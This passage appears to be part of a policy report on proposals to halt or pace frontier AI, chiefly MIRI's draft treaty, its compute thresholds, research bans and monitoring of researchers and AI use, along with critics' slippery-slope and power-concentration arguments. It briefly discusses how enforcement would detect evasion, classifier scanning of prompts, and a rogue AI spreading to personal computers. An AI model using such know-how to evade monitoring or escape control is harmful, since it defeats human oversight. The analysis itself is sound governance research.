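In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has since reached 1,171 signatures. Its signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

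The letter's signatories don't ask anyone to pause now. The letter is a real request to a government, but its signatories work for AI companies and it names no longtermist organization as author or funder, so this report uses it only for comparison. It also contains none of the details the eight questions cover. Any tool that could slow every leading developer would have to detect one that secretly continued, and the signatories don't say how much monitoring that would take.

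The Future of Life Institute, a longtermist organization by its aims, went further in October 2025. It organized an appeal whose signatories included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former aide to President Trump (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025). The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it will be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public firmly supports developing it. More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, according to the institute. The Center for AI Safety later counted over 50,000 in its AI Safety Newsletter, and the institute now appears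 to list about 134,000.

In a poll the institute released at the same time, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, since a person can dislike the absence of regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing a race. The 64 per cent figure is better evidence that a majority opposes one.

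Hardin's release lists the loss of freedoms and civil liberties among the dangers of superintelligence, so the organizers at least believe they are defending liberty. The statement calls for a prohibition with two conditions, but it names no government, regulator or penalty, and nobody to judge when scientists have reached a consensus. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". A legislature could satisfy the statement with a licensing rule for a handful of companies, or with something much harsher.

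### Limits built into hardware

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, sets out a fuller programme in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) summarizes it. Aguirre wants to prevent AI that is smarter than humans, autonomous and general in its abilities all at once. He would enforce limits on computing power through features in the chips, and impose heavier legal liability on developers of systems that combine these traits. The essay is an argument rather than a draft law, and its controls would apply to chips and developers.

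Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe a similar scheme called a Compute Pause Button. Chips would have tamper-proof caps on how much computation they can do, or would need a renewable licence to keep working. A global registry would track each chip, and sellers would check their customers' identities. Most of the authors are independent researchers who worked together through AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, and one belongs to PauseAI, a campaign group. They ask policymakers, chipmakers and international bodies to start planning now, but don't claim that the technology or the political support exists. They took most of their mechanisms from researchers at MIRI, which has since written a complete draft agreement.

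### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI, which Jaan Tallinn's fund supports, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They say that AI companies are not on course to learn how to control a superintelligence before they build one, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They propose to stop progress in general-purpose AI for as long as it takes to solve the problem, possibly decades. People could go on using existing models.

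Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their draft agreement does not exist, and they present the draft as an illustration and a goal to work towards. They also list measures that governments could begin today, such as tracking AI chips, setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing, and developing chips that regulators can limit remotely. They sketch six stages that lead from measures like these to the full agreement and beyond, but call the sequence a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". MIRI is therefore asking governments now for the listed measures, which it hopes will lead to the full agreement.

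The initial Executive Council would consist of the United States and China, a one-party state. The two could admit others to the council, which could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that ran the system from day to day. Together they could amend the agreement, and so change the rules on AI for every country that joined, without a vote by the other members.

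Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, except for approved purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology. That limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for reporting duties. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to consent in writing before the run could start. Below 10^22 FLOP, anybody could train a model without permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP.

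No one could keep a cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could keep their chips where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move theirs to a bigger facility and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could compensate people whose property it took. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, although Scher and colleagues' timetable allows two years for the smallest. Intelligence services would look for chips with satellite images, electricity data and informants. Police and other domestic authorities would use sales records, searches, interviews with technicians and sting operations against smugglers.

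Inspectors, sealed cameras and sensors would then monitor what the registered chips were doing. If the technical body could not tell whether a cluster complied with the rules, the owner would have to switch it off.

The agreement would also let members use force. If a member had credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, harm civilians as little as practical, and stop when the threat ended. The council would review the attack, and other members would promise not to retaliate if the attack was measured. This resembles the 2002 passage, quoted by Cremer and Kemp, in which Bostrom treated the development of an extinction-level technology as an act of aggression. People outside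 MIRI have made similar proposals. Barnett and colleagues describe a 2025 plan by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and two co-authors, in which states deter one another from building destabilizing AI by threatening sabotage.

### How long sixteen chips would take

The limit of 16 H100s makes sense only in combination with the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision format, and achieve half of their rated speed. An H100 is rated at about 1.98 × 10^15 such operations per second, so 16 of them would manage:

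16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent of the rated speed, as in the earlier estimate for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the times rise to 18 days and five years. On the paper's assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 threshold in less than three hours.

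A private owner of 16 chips could therefore break the reporting rule within weeks but would need much longer to break the ban. Ten such owners who managed to train one model together over the internet could break the ban in about ten weeks. That explains why the draft forbids research into training across scattered clusters.

The paper correctly says that few hobbyists would notice the chip limit, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The lower training threshold would affect many more people. On chips rented at $2 to $3 an hour, a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost roughly $6,000 to $21,000, which a university department or a small company can afford. That is enough compute to train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens, far below the frontier. A doctoral student in São Paulo would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese inspector to do such a run.

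### Banning research and watching researchers

Controlling chips would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. By the estimate Scher and colleagues use, the amount needed falls to about a third of the previous year's each year. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and say that trying would not be morally desirable, so they propose stopping the research that reduces the computation needed.

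The draft would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and techniques for evading the agreement. A division of the technical body would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Member governments would monitor controlled research. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or allow anyone in their territory to carry it out. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Each country would set its own penalties, though Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

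To check that the ban was working, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working close to them. Officials could also monitor where these people were employed and place auditors in organizations that looked risky. The number of people involved depends on where governments draw the line:

| Group | Estimate by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|
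| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The paper estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. A police force could monitor that many people, but it is a lot of people to monitor without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. The paper would extend monitoring to semiconductor engineers only if states would accept the extra cost, and suggests that monitoring the companies would be cheaper.

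### Twenty-eight ways to check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) lists 28 mechanisms as options for enforcing such a ban. Scher writes that some are not ready and that some may turn out to be undesirable, but the list is drawn from a larger set, from which Scher left out the least promising.

Many of the proposed measures are mild. Organizations could keep records for inspectors, employees could sign statements that no forbidden work was under way, and whistleblowers could receive money and asylum. Scher also suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve search warrants, a check that the draft agreement lacks.

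Others would extend into people's working and private lives. Intelligence agencies could intercept the communications of people with the relevant skills and question those close to them. Researchers might have to use work devices with monitoring software overseen by outside inspectors, or work in secure rooms without their own phones. They might also have to register plans for projects in the controlled category before starting them, and submit the results for review before publishing. The list also includes polygraph tests, although Scher notes that scientists have not established their reliability.

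These measures would also affect people who are not researchers. If governments intercepted the communications of 50,000 people, each in touch with 100 others, they could collect messages from up to five million people, or somewhat fewer because some contacts would be shared.

Scher focuses on people because the research itself is hard to detect. A MIRI colleague, Peter Barnett, estimated that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster that small. A law might prevent much of the research without surveillance, since most people avoid crimes that could send them to prison. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

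The most serious measure for the public is monitoring how people use AI. Software would examine users' prompts, the tools a model used and its answers for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already scan conversations for some prohibited uses, such as help with biological weapons, but they would now have to prove to outside inspectors that the scanning covered everybody. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them each week, it would flag 800,000 people, far more than the number of frontier researchers. Under Scher's proposal, software would make the first check and pass only some cases to a human, but those cases would include private conversations about unrelated subjects.

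Scher ranks this kind of automated monitoring among the best methods for organizations that have declared themselves, so a defender cannot dismiss it as a minor suggestion. It would become more important as AI took over research from people. Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that the models of August 2025 could advance superintelligence by themselves, and they warned that controlling the use of more capable models would need more invasive measures. Less than a year later, *Pacing the Frontier* said that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. An agreement signed now might therefore need the content monitoring that the 2025 draft mostly avoids.

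A government acting in a hurry would have the intrusive methods first, which adds to the worry. Barnett and colleagues find no technical obstacle to tracking researchers or spying on AI projects, but they say that automated auditors, which could protect privacy, and monitoring features inside chips lack working prototypes. They also list limits on sales of home computers, perhaps with compulsory monitoring of some hardware, though they hope to exempt consumers. They suggest research into how to shut down parts of the electricity grid if a rogue AI spread to personal computers.

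MIRI's Scher warns that bad actors could misuse the mechanisms for political repression and to suppress legitimate research, and that some of the mechanisms would need extremely careful implementation. The catalogue mentions privacy-preserving designs for several of them but leaves most of the safeguards to future work.

### Whether a race would be worse

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, but they argue that the alternative is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with few ways to remove them. In their view, a halt would give the world time to build institutions first. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear sites and restricts nuclear research. They think narrow legal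 authority, transparency and shared international control could limit abuse.

A specialist in AI computing who played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls has made the opposite case, in a forum post directed at people who favour a halt. The adviser argues that a delay would be harmful if it required a regime with control over the world's computing power, whereas people who favour a halt often describe the choice as one between a high risk of extinction and a harmless delay. Whoever ran the regime would hold great power and, at a time when democracies are weakening, might use it to become impossible to remove. The resulting future could contain so much suffering and so little freedom that it would be worse than extinction. The adviser thinks the risks of such controls are probably greater than the risks they are meant to reduce, but that some export controls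 and customer checks are justified.

This is the totalitarian charge in longtermist terms, and the two sides disagree about which path is more likely to end in a permanent tyranny. MIRI's reply depends on superintelligence being possible fairly soon and on the agreement stopping it. If superintelligence is a long way off, the world would live under the controls for decades with little benefit. The adviser's argument depends on somebody capturing the regime. The mutual veto makes that harder for Washington or Beijing acting alone, but it doesn't protect a third country if the two agree. It also doesn't stop a government from using its new domestic powers against its own researchers.

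MIRI's argument would be stronger if the safeguards were in the text. The draft protects trade secrets and state secrets in some detail. For example, inspectors may not remove data, and a researcher's own government may sit in on interviews to prevent misconduct. But the government's presence does little to protect a researcher who fears that government, and the draft does not limit what a country may do with the information it gathers on its own scientists.

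### Chips, uranium and nerve gas

Supporters of chip controls often compare them with controls on uranium, but the adviser argues in the post that chips are harder to monitor without invading people's privacy. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can follow it from the mine to the power station without learning anything about the people who use the electricity. A chip is a general-purpose tool, so inspectors can't tell whether it is being used dangerously without looking at what its users are doing. The adviser spent months looking for a technical method that would detect only dangerous uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

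The comparison with uranium is stronger for a ban on large training runs than the adviser allows. With the methods of 2025, chips that are training a model must exchange data much faster than chips that are running a finished one. Inspectors could therefore prevent most large-scale training by requiring slow connections between the chips, without reading anybody's conversations. The adviser is right about a ban on certain uses of a finished model, because inspectors would have to read requests to tell one for help with forbidden research from one for a recipe.

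Scher and colleagues cite arms control precedents for nearly every article of the draft. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, and inspectors monitor over 700 nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production plants and destroyed most of them under verification. These examples show that countries will let foreigners inspect sensitive industrial sites, but they are much weaker precedents for the rest of the draft.

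| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Nuclear material and the sites that hold it | Weapons, former weapons plants and some chemical factories | Chips, training runs and researchers |
| Who can order a challenge inspection | The IAEA can ask for a special inspection, but a state may refuse | Any member, unless three quarters of the council vote against it | The United States and China, if both agree |
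| Peaceful research | Protected as a right | Allowed | Banned if it would make general AI more capable |
| Notice for leaving | Three months | 90 days | 12 months, with the surrender or disabling of all large chip clusters |

The row on challenge inspections shows a serious imbalance in the draft. The United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory by withholding consent, while other members would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Under the chemical convention, a small country can demand a short-notice inspection of a large one, though no member has ever used the right.

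Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the rules on leaving also go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. A country that left could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. They cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 air strikes on its nuclear sites as precedents for using force. But individual states carried out those acts, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not commit its members to tolerating them.

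The main precedent cited for the draft's restrictions on research is American secrecy law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case. Mark and Scher themselves concluded that a similar rule for AI research would be a classic prior restraint. A gentler precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. The draft adopts the idea of tracking scientists' employment but makes no firm promise to pay them.

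### The draft and the catalogue under the eight questions

The draft's controls on chips, its treatment of researchers and the catalogue's option of scanning AI use need separate answers.

| Question | Chips and training | Researchers | Scanning of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people? | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents and anyone training above 10^22 FLOP | Probably tens of thousands | Everybody who uses AI on monitored chips |
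| What data, and any content? | Chip locations, training code and training data | Jobs and interviews; communications and work devices under the catalogue's options | Prompts and answers |
| Suspicion required? | No | No, relevant expertise is enough | No |
| Independent approval first? | Inspectors approve training; no court mentioned | None in the draft; the catalogue suggests a judge for search warrants | None mentioned |
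| Penalties? | Refusal, shutdown or loss of chips; sanctions or attack for states | Set by each country, perhaps including prison | None specified |
| How long? | No end date | No end date | As long as the research ban |
| Appeal? | For states only | Researchers may ask officials to clarify or redraw the rules | None mentioned |
| Who holds the power? | The United States and China, through the technical body | National agencies, with American and Chinese interviewers | Inspectors and AI companies |

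The controls on chips are extremely strict, but they are not mass surveillance, because they collect information about machines and the organizations that own large numbers of them. Training data may contain personal details, which the draft tries to protect by logging who sees them and forbidding copies.

Scanning everyone's use of AI would be mass surveillance in the full sense, because it would examine what a large part of the population writes without requiring any suspicion. Apart from the freedom tag, no other measure considered so far would expose so much of what ordinary people say. The evidence that MIRI wants it is limited, because it appears in a catalogue and not in the agreement, which favors stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them. But Scher goes beyond listing it and recommends it as especially useful.

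The treatment of researchers is the best evidence for the charge, because it is in the draft itself. Monitoring the employment of tens of thousands of people because of what they know is a mild form of mass surveillance. It would become severe if it included the interception of messages listed in the catalogue. The research ban would also silence scientists, who could not teach or publish prohibited work. The head of the technical body could widen the restrictions overnight, and the change would stand for 30 days before it needed the council's approval. A researcher could ask the same body to reconsider, but the draft provides no court or other independent tribunal. Individual countries could add one, and in the United States judges would probably insist on it. But by the standard set earlier, a draft treaty is judged as written, and this one would suspend the liberty of a whole profession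 indefinitely.

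## Slippery slopes: how limited measures might grow, and whether they have

Most of the measures that legislators have seriously considered would put duties on a few companies. Many critics accept this but predict that the measures will grow. *AI doomers will doom us*, a blog post adapted from a video, gives the popular version of this argument. It predicts that inspectors who begin with data centres will have to move on to ordinary processors, chip factories and electricity use, and that the authority employing them will then look for other technologies to stop. Anyone could predict the same kind of growth for any law, so the prediction needs to be tested.

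### When one step makes the next more likely

The American law professor Eugene Volokh worked out such a test in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He counts as a slippery slope any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will later make decision B, which you oppose. The question is whether later voters, judges and officials are likely to draw a line between A and B, not whether a sensible person could.

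A can help B by making B cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras. A fifth of the voters want no cameras. Another fifth want them only if the police soon erase the recordings and don't use face recognition. The other 60 per cent want archives and face recognition as well. Suppose 30 per cent of each pro-camera group object to the price. The full system would then get 42 per cent of the vote (0.7 × 60) and fail, but plain cameras would get 56 per cent (0.7 × 80) and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, price is no longer an objection, and the full system wins with 60 per cent. The voters who wanted only limited cameras have helped to bring about the result they most wanted to avoid, even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

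A first step can also change attitudes. Many people assume that if a law exists, the reasons for it are sound, and then accept other laws that rest on the same reasons. In Reason's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, Volokh adds that the effect depends on what people think those reasons were. A first step can also create political momentum. When a movement wins a vote, legislators conclude that it is stronger than they thought and become less willing to oppose it next time.

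Volokh does not think every slope is slippery, and he points out that a firm constitutional barrier to a later measure can make the first one safer to support. He wants anyone who predicts a slippery slope to name the mechanism. It is fair to ask this of the critics, who have named at least four routes from limited AI rules to something worse.

### Thresholds that have to fall

Limits on compute are exposed to this argument because dangerous models get cheaper to train. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues assume in MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors who wanted to go on catching the same models would have to cut their limits by two thirds every year. The time this takes is the logarithm of the total reduction divided by the logarithm of the yearly one:

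- from 16 H100-equivalents to one: log 16 / log 3 ≈ 2.5 years
- from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24: log 100 / log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

After four years the chip limit would be a fifth of an H100, roughly the power of an expensive gaming card. Hardware also gets cheaper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, puts the improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. Together the two trends cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year, so a job that needed $500,000 worth of chips in 2025 would need about $2,200 worth in 2029. Home computers give worse value for this work than data-centre chips, so they would reach that point later.

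A government in that position could leave the limit where it was, but after four years the owner of 16 unmonitored chips could do what had once taken about 1,300, and the limit would have little practical effect. The government could instead keep lowering the limit until it covered computers in people's homes. Or it could restrict the research that makes training cheaper, as Scher and colleagues propose because they believe any "non-draconian" system of checks would otherwise last only a few years. This is what Volokh calls a need for enforcement. People who dislike intrusive rules may still prefer them to a rule that has plainly stopped working.

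The argument depends on how fast the compute needed for a fixed performance falls, and estimates of that rate vary a great deal. The threefold figure comes from Anson Ho and others, who in 2024 compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, within a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

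Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a faster rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability. Among models built to the same recipe, capability rose by 0.168 points whenever training compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). At the frontier, better methods alone added 0.297 points a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6. The 0.168 is an average over only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50. In December 2025, MIRI's technical governance team argued that the factor might be 60 for "catch-up" progress, where latecomers match what others have already achieved.

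| Yearly fall in compute needed | 16 chips to one | 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 4.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times (MIRI's catch-up estimate) | 8 months | 13 months |

Catch-up progress is probably the better measure, since an evader would copy existing models. But progress also seems to be much slower for small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that runs of 10^16 FLOP became perhaps 20 times more efficient over a decade, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000 times. At that slower pace, the chip limit would take nine years to fall to one chip. A run of 10^16 FLOP is a million times smaller than the smallest that MIRI would monitor, so the right figure for MIRI's limits is probably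 between the two. Progress also comes in jumps, so a limit might hold for years and then fail within months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute at once.

The arithmetic is therefore sound enough to be a worry for any rule meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach. But legislators chose the thresholds in the reporting laws now in force to single out the largest developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the biggest training runs grows about fivefold a year. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that kept pace with those runs would rise to about 6 × 10^28 in four years, while one that tracked a fixed capability would fall to about 10^24. Nothing in these laws pushes their thresholds down towards the level of home computers, and so far the political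 pressure has been to raise them, as with the proposal to increase the European threshold tenfold.

MIRI is not the only longtermist organization to have considered consumer machines. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that counts as longtermist because of its aim, published a recommendation called Plan A. In the group's *AI 2040*, the United States and China regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers linked together. Nobody could assemble that many in secret. The largest successful training run across scattered machines has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used specialized AI chips.

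Plan A still contains a contingency for consumer hardware. If production were heading for about twice its present level, which at current growth would happen in the mid-2030s, governments might cap it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign ordinary chips so that they could not train AI. Plan A thus already includes the extension that critics predict, but it would apply at the factory and would not require searching anyone's laptop. The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because it concerns a frontier model. If compute needs fell threefold a year, matching today's frontier four years from now would take about 0.1 per cent of today's devices.

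### New uses for registries and identity checks

Function creep is the use of a power or a dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it. In 2020, for example, Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app that recorded which phones had been near one another, and ministers said that officials would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021 the government told parliament that the police could also demand the data, and had done so in a murder case. But function creep is not inevitable. Germany's motorway toll system photographs lorries, but the toll law barred the police from using the data, and parliament kept that ban for well over a decade although interior ministers asked for access.

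A registry of AI chips would be useful for enforcing tariffs, sanctions and tax law, which are unrelated to human extinction. It would also make stricter measures easier, because a government that knows where every advanced chip is can ration, tax or seize them without having to look for them first. Volokh makes the same point about guns, and adds that a list of owners might give the police the probable cause they need for a search warrant.

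The essay in defence of Plan A replies that chip rules would resemble American rules on controlled drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, prescriptions go into a state database, and nobody calls the result a panopticon. The author guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. The comparison is reassuring about scale, since there are fewer chip factories than drug factories, but less so about function creep. Oregon required a court order before the police could see a patient's entry in its prescription database. Federal drug agents demanded records with subpoenas that no judge had approved, and in 2017 an appeals court ruled that federal law overrode Oregon's requirement.

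*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* has a better point about who builds these systems. In January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, the Trump administration required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, make sure those customers verified their own customers, and certify the physical security of the sites. Hardly anybody objected. Companies were also already scanning chats to enforce their own rules. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the killer's account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the police. Within weeks, and without any longtermist organization having to ask, Canada's AI minister summoned the company to discuss when it should report users.

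*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that Plan A would make such creep easier. The plan would give governments physical access, through taps on optical cables, to nearly all the work that AI systems do, in readable form. It also promises "zero data retention", under which companies don't store what consumers type. But by the critic's account, the world could devote only 100,000 H100-equivalents to services with a full promise of this kind and 100 million to services with a partial one, compared with 100 billion to services with none. The promises would therefore cover about 0.1 per cent of the permitted computing power. The critic expects governments to drop them because the rest of the deal works without them.

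One of the plan's authors answered that the plan would also work with far more private use and without its ban on new open-weight models (models whose weights anybody can download). The same author asked whether any rival plan would stop a government from becoming authoritarian. The concession matters more than the question, because if the plan works with more privacy, its authors have no strong reason to leave the privacy out.

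### Rules that tighten more easily than they loosen

Most regulation is biased toward keeping or tightening rules. An official who relaxes a safety rule shortly before a disaster will be blamed, but one who keeps a useless rule for 20 years will probably never hear from the people who would have benefited from its repeal. Some drafters have strengthened this bias. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have made it harder for judges to overturn rules that tightened a requirement than rules that loosened one, and under MIRI's draft a single official could widen the research restrictions overnight.

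Voting rules can have a similar effect. In another of Volokh's examples, a change in the law needs 55 per cent support because legislatures favour the status quo. A harshly enforced ban on marijuana gets 50 per cent and fails, but a lightly enforced ban gets 60 per cent and passes. When people flout it, some voters who disliked the ban find that they dislike contempt for the law even more, so harsh enforcement now gets 60 per cent and passes. A proposal to legalise marijuana again gets only 50 per cent, so the harsh ban stays. A limit on small clusters of chips could be tightened in the same way if evasion became common and embarrassing.

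However, strengthening a weak law is just as hard as relaxing a strict one, and American AI policy has depended heavily on presidents, who can cancel an order in a day. The danger of controls becoming permanent is greatest in a treaty like MIRI's draft, which has no end date and which either the United States or China could refuse to relax.

### Power in a few hands

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objects to licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to the paper on frontier regulation by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen because nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. He concludes that a regulator who insists on safety will let the public use models only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while people inside the companies keep the full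 version.

If AI becomes as powerful as the advocates of licensing fear, Howard argues, those insiders will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate them. They can use the model to build the next one. Others will try to steal the model or get themselves hired. A board that decides who may build such systems would be worth capturing, since it might be the most powerful group in the world. Society might never undo the arrangement. Howard would regulate how people use AI, especially in medicine and other high-risk settings, and leave development open.

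Howard's case is strongest on capture and weakest where he says that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. He also says that models are easy to copy and almost impossible to contain. If both claims are true, a government that waits for harmful use may act too late. Howard answers that defenders would have the same models and that they outnumber attackers.

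Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from the opposite forecast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control, like electricity. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so a government could maintain these limits only with increasingly draconian measures. If the limits held, a flaw in one of the few permitted models would affect everything built on it, much as computer worms once exploited the near-universal use of Windows. Only the staff of a few companies could then do safety research that needs full access to the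 models.

They prefer resilience, by which they mean preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The organizations they criticize would welcome much of what they propose: disclosure by developers, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. Their position is compatible with reporting laws like SB 53, but not with licences. They also think a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, which is a better objection to a research ban than any forecast.

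Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that promoting open models and competition would make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrived, and they call this tension inescapable. They would accept the risk for now while improving governments' readiness to change course. This position is less persuasive to anyone who thinks superintelligence might arrive within a few years, because it assumes governments will have time to adapt.

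Some people who want controls also worry about how that power could be used. A paper in favour of governing compute, described in Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations*, warns that powerful actors, including corporations, may try to use the state's authority for their own ends. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, says that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when Snowden worked with the National Security Agency, but that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. It ends by warning that centralized means may never lead to a decentralized future.

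Plan A replies that the present race is leading to concentrated power anyway, since one company or one government may win it. It calls for companies to publish their methods and share computing power more widely, and predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Even the friendly essay doubts this, because a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open-weight models and skip the duty to publish. In the discussion below the critique, another commenter made the more general argument that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a similar alternative that gives more power to the people carrying it out, and that those people choose which plan to follow. This seems about right as a warning about agreements between two governments with no court above them, but it is too pessimistic as a universal law,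 since constitutions do sometimes bind the people who write them.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

Three years is a short time to look for a slippery slope, but the critics made their predictions early enough to allow a first check. Many of the measures that longtermist organizations supported were weakened or blocked. President Trump revoked the federal reporting order, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed a milder bill, and Congress loosened the Chip Security Act. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, so in that case the first law made the second one less strict.

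DNA screening, by contrast, is a limited measure that grew. The American policy of November 2026 is much stricter than the 2024 framework it replaced, and a pending bill would extend screening to private buyers. The earlier framework probably made the later policy easier to write. But the rules still cover only people who buy synthetic DNA.

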